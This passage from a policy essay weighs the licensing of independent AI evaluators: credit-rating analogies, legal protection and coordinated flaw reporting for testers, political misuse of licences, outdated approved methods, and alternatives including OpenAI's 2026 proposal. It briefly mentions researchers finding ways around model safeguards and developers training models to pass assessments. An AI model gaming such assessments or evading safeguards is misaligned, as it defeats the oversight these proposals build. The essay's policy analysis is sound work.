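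More competition may have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Fitch gained more market share in some industries than in others, so they could compare the two larger agencies' ratings across industries and over time. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well.

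The inequality on bias suggests why this could happen. A borrower can more easily leave after a bad rating when there is another respected agency, which raises *q*. Competition also reduces the profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, which lowers *L*.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose borrowers had higher ratings for other reasons. The two studies don't justify keeping new evaluators out, but they give a legislature reason not to rely on competition to keep evaluators strict. More evaluators would be most useful if an outside body assigned them, because a developer then couldn't threaten to replace an old evaluator with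 a new one.

Licensing could also protect established developers if evaluators were scarce and smaller developers had to wait for one. Amuse on X, a pseudonymous opinion newsletter, imagines a market in which only three firms may inspect and each appointment takes nine months. It accepts that the FRONTIER Act requires an IVO only for very large developers, which could afford to keep one on retainer. The objection would be much stronger if Congress later extended the requirement to small companies.

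Most of the newsletter's remedies would be useful regardless of its politics. It proposes published waiting times, entry standards that an evaluator with a different technical approach can meet, and written reasons for rejections. Developers might also carry valid evidence from one evaluator to the next, which would save months of repeated work. But this would make it easier to leave a strict evaluator, so the authority should also send the new evaluator the old one's unfavourable findings.

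These measures would not remove the fixed cost of getting a licence. A consultancy can spread the cost of lawyers and secure offices over many clients, while a group of ten biologists cannot. Hundreds of small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which may have removed weak firms, but a field with a few dozen organisations could withstand far fewer losses. Grants for application costs would help, and so would a cheaper licence limited to one subject area.

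### Academics, journalists and other independent testers

Whether licensing would exclude independent testers depends on how much testing work requires a licence. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require one only for those "seeking to act as an IVO". A journalist could still test a public chatbot without a licence, which a broader requirement might prohibit.

Even a narrow licence could exclude people indirectly. A developer might give early access only to licence holders and tell everyone else that it was following the government's standard. It could also dismiss a critical study because its authors had no licence. Legislators can't prevent such dismissals, but they could state that the licence creates no presumption against unlicensed evaluators' findings.

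Independent testers face legal risks even without licensing. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that developers' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which thorough testing can involve. They summarise a longer paper by 34 authors, including specialists in law, security and machine learning. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported that experts at its workshop with Stanford and MIT also saw a need for legal protection.

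Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its published testing rules. They also want developers to pay bounties for reports of both safety problems and the security faults that existing schemes often focus on.

Their reporting system would work as follows:

1. The tester fills in a standard report identifying the system, describing the flaw and explaining how to reproduce it. For a harmful output, the report also gives statistics on how often it appears.
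2. A central Disclosure Coordination Center sends the report to everyone who may need to act, such as the developer, companies that build products on the model, and government agencies.
3. The companies have a set period to fix the problem, which the centre can help them extend if the flaw is sensitive.
4. The centre then releases the report to the public.

The central body matters because different models often share a flaw. A researcher who finds a way around one company's safeguards might tell only that company, while the same trick still works on four others.

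Under a voluntary safe harbour, the developer writes the rules that testers must follow. Its promise not to sue wouldn't necessarily stop it from closing a critic's account, and wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies. A statute could protect good-faith testing of public models and forbid developers from closing testers' accounts in retaliation. It would still need to exclude people who steal data or publish working instructions for an attack, and judges would sometimes disagree about who had acted in good faith.

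None of this gives an outsider access to an unreleased model. A university team that needed that access could work under a licensed evaluator, or the authority could approve the team for a single study after checking its security. Either arrangement would delay its work, but a team that tests only public models would not need one.

### Political control through licences

A licence gives officials more control over evaluators than a grant does. Cancelling a grant removes part of an evaluator's income, but an evaluator that loses its licence cannot do licensed work for any client, even if private donors pay for all of it.

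In the earlier example of incentives, a licensed evaluator stood to lose $50 million if someone exposed a false report. Suppose losing its licence would cost the same amount, and an honest report that the government dislikes raises the chance of losing it by five percentage points. Publishing that report then costs the evaluator an expected $2.5 million (0.05 × $50 million). Pooled funding reduced the pressure from the developer to $1 million in that example, so the government's power to revoke licences, which helps deter false reports, can also deter honest ones, and would now do so more strongly than pressure from the developer.

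Governments already make serious decisions about AI without showing much evidence. In June 2026 the American government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model, days after launch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the danger and said the government had shown almost none of its evidence. An authority could similarly accuse an evaluator of mishandling secrets and keep the evidence classified.

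Outsiders can find it hard to tell when a regulator is retaliating. Egan-Jones, a credit rating agency, lowered its rating of US government debt in July 2011. In January 2013 it settled SEC charges that it had misstated its experience when it applied for recognition in 2008, and accepted a ban of at least 18 months on issuing officially recognised ratings of governments and asset-backed securities. The SEC had a legitimate reason to act, since an agency shouldn't gain recognition by exaggerating its experience. But a regulator that wanted to punish the downgrade could have brought the same case.

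Broad grounds for revocation make this problem worse. The FRONTIER Act's grounds include using obsolete methods and losing independence from the AI industry. Experts disagree about methods and most people in the field have some tie to a developer, so an official could probably make either case against almost any evaluator, and the bill's expert panels could only advise.

A better law would set narrow grounds for withdrawing a licence, require written reasons and let an independent tribunal decide. The evaluator would keep its licence during an appeal unless there was a serious security risk. The authority would also have to show that it treated evaluators the same whether their reports were favourable or unfavourable, for example by publishing how often it investigated each group.

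Such rules work less well when the authority quietly refuses to renew a licence. Renewal could be automatic unless the authority proved a fault, though this would make it harder to remove an evaluator whose skills had declined. An appeal procedure cannot help an evaluator that softens a report because it fears an investigation, since there is no decision to appeal.

Moving licensing power away from ministers would reduce pressure from them. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. But if developers funded such a body and sat on its board, evaluators would again depend on the companies they assess. A licensing board whose members serve fixed terms, with neither government nor industry holding a majority, seems safer than a single appointed official.

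### Approved methods that go out of date

A licence can also slow improvement if evaluators must keep to the methods the authority approved. This would be a serious drawback because, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), reliable evaluations remain notoriously difficult to build.

As Fathom points out, the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of methods to each IVO. This is much better than a statutory list of benchmarks, which Congress might take years to amend.

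An IVO could lose its licence for departing seriously from the plan it submitted. Replacing an old test with a better one should be safe, but only if an official agreed that the new test was better. A cautious IVO might therefore keep running the old test and spend less time on the new one. It would also risk losing its licence if its methods became obsolete.

An authority could let evaluators change a method by giving notice, and it could object within, say, 30 days if it saw a problem. It could also require them to reserve a fifth of each assessment for tests outside their plans. This would give evaluators time to follow up unexpected results and make it harder for developers to train a model to pass the assessment.

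Letting evaluators choose their own methods makes their results harder to compare. If one evaluator finds a model safe and another finds a rival's model dangerous, readers can't tell whether the models or the tests differ. A small set of common tests would help, as long as evaluators could still choose the rest of their methods. Under either approach, a licensing authority may not know whether a new method works until someone finds a danger that the method missed.

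### Alternatives to a licence

Legislators could try to improve evaluations without deciding who may do them.

| Alternative | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and registration | Shows evaluators' funding, ties and past misconduct | Competence |
| Public ratings | Warn readers about weak evaluators | Developers that want a weak evaluator |
| Evaluators' liability | Compensates victims and rewards care | Damage larger than the evaluator or its insurer can pay |
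| Insurers' requirements | Bring in a buyer that loses money if an evaluator misses a fault | Losses above the policy limit |
| OpenAI's proposal | Gives evaluators common methods and certifies some of them | The developer's choice of evaluator |

Registration is the cheapest option and excludes hardly anyone. It also gives officials less power, as long as they must register every applicant that discloses the required facts. But readers would need to notice a worrying disclosure and understand what it implies.

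A public rating would provide a judgement of an evaluator as well as the facts about it. An evaluator with a poor rating could keep working, so a mistaken rating would do less damage than a mistaken refusal of a licence. But as with certification, a developer looking for leniency might prefer a poorly rated evaluator unless customers, insurers or a regulator rejected its reports. If they did, the rating would start to work like a licence, and officials could misuse it in the same way.

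Under a liability rule, evaluators could operate without prior approval. An evaluator that did careless work would have to compensate the people it harmed, which would raise *L* without giving a minister the power to close the evaluator. But victims would have to prove that a better evaluation would have prevented the harm, and a lawsuit could take years. The liability cap suggested earlier would also leave the developer or the public to bear any losses above it.

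An insurer that covers a developer could insist on an evaluator it trusts, but it would care only about losses up to the policy limit. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is $5 million, compared with $200 million for society. The insurer would therefore pay at most $5 million to prevent the disaster, even if a $20 million evaluation would do so. A rich developer could also go without insurance. Insurers' requirements should thus work better for common, moderate losses than for the catastrophes that frontier evaluators mainly study.

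### OpenAI's 2026 proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, combines several of these ideas. Each large developer would hire an independent third party each year to audit whether it had followed its safety frameworks and the law. The audits would use common standards, but the proposal doesn't require auditors to hold a licence.

Developers above certain capability thresholds would also need periodic technical assessments from CAISI-certified organisations. CAISI would develop the methods. The assessments would focus first on progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models that companies use internally, the security of frontier models and the monitoring of their behaviour.

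CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models itself before release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

The proposal addresses several objections to licensing. It would introduce new duties gradually and let CAISI give grants to new assessors. Companies could keep sharing models with independent researchers and other outside testers, because OpenAI doesn't want a "single institutional gatekeeper". Common methods would make reports easier to compare and would stop developers from choosing the evaluator with the easiest tests.

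Fathom called OpenAI's version the weakest of three recent proposals because developers would hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators. Fathom is right about the yearly audit but overlooks the certified assessors. If a developer had to use a CAISI-certified organisation for a compulsory assessment, certification would work as a licence, with the same risks of scarcity and political control. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom praised, also has the developer hire its own IVO, though the IVO must be licensed.

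Fathom's other criticism is stronger. OpenAI would have CAISI set the methods of assessment, whereas Anthropic's framework and the June draft of the federal bill would have it set the safety outcome. Under OpenAI's plan, an assessor could follow CAISI's method and report a serious danger without any rule for deciding whether the danger was too great. A fixed method is also more likely to go out of date, especially since the Institute for Security and Technology expects CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it measures.

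OpenAI has since supported a wider range of measures. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed California's designation of assessors and registration of auditors on the company's behalf, while still preferring federal standards. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a senior OpenAI executive backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for third-party reviews later in September. OpenAI's support makes compulsory outside assessment more likely to pass, but these measures would leave developers free to choose and pay their assessors. Common methods limit what a developer can gain from that choice but can't eliminate the gain, because an assessor still decides how hard to look and how to describe what it finds.
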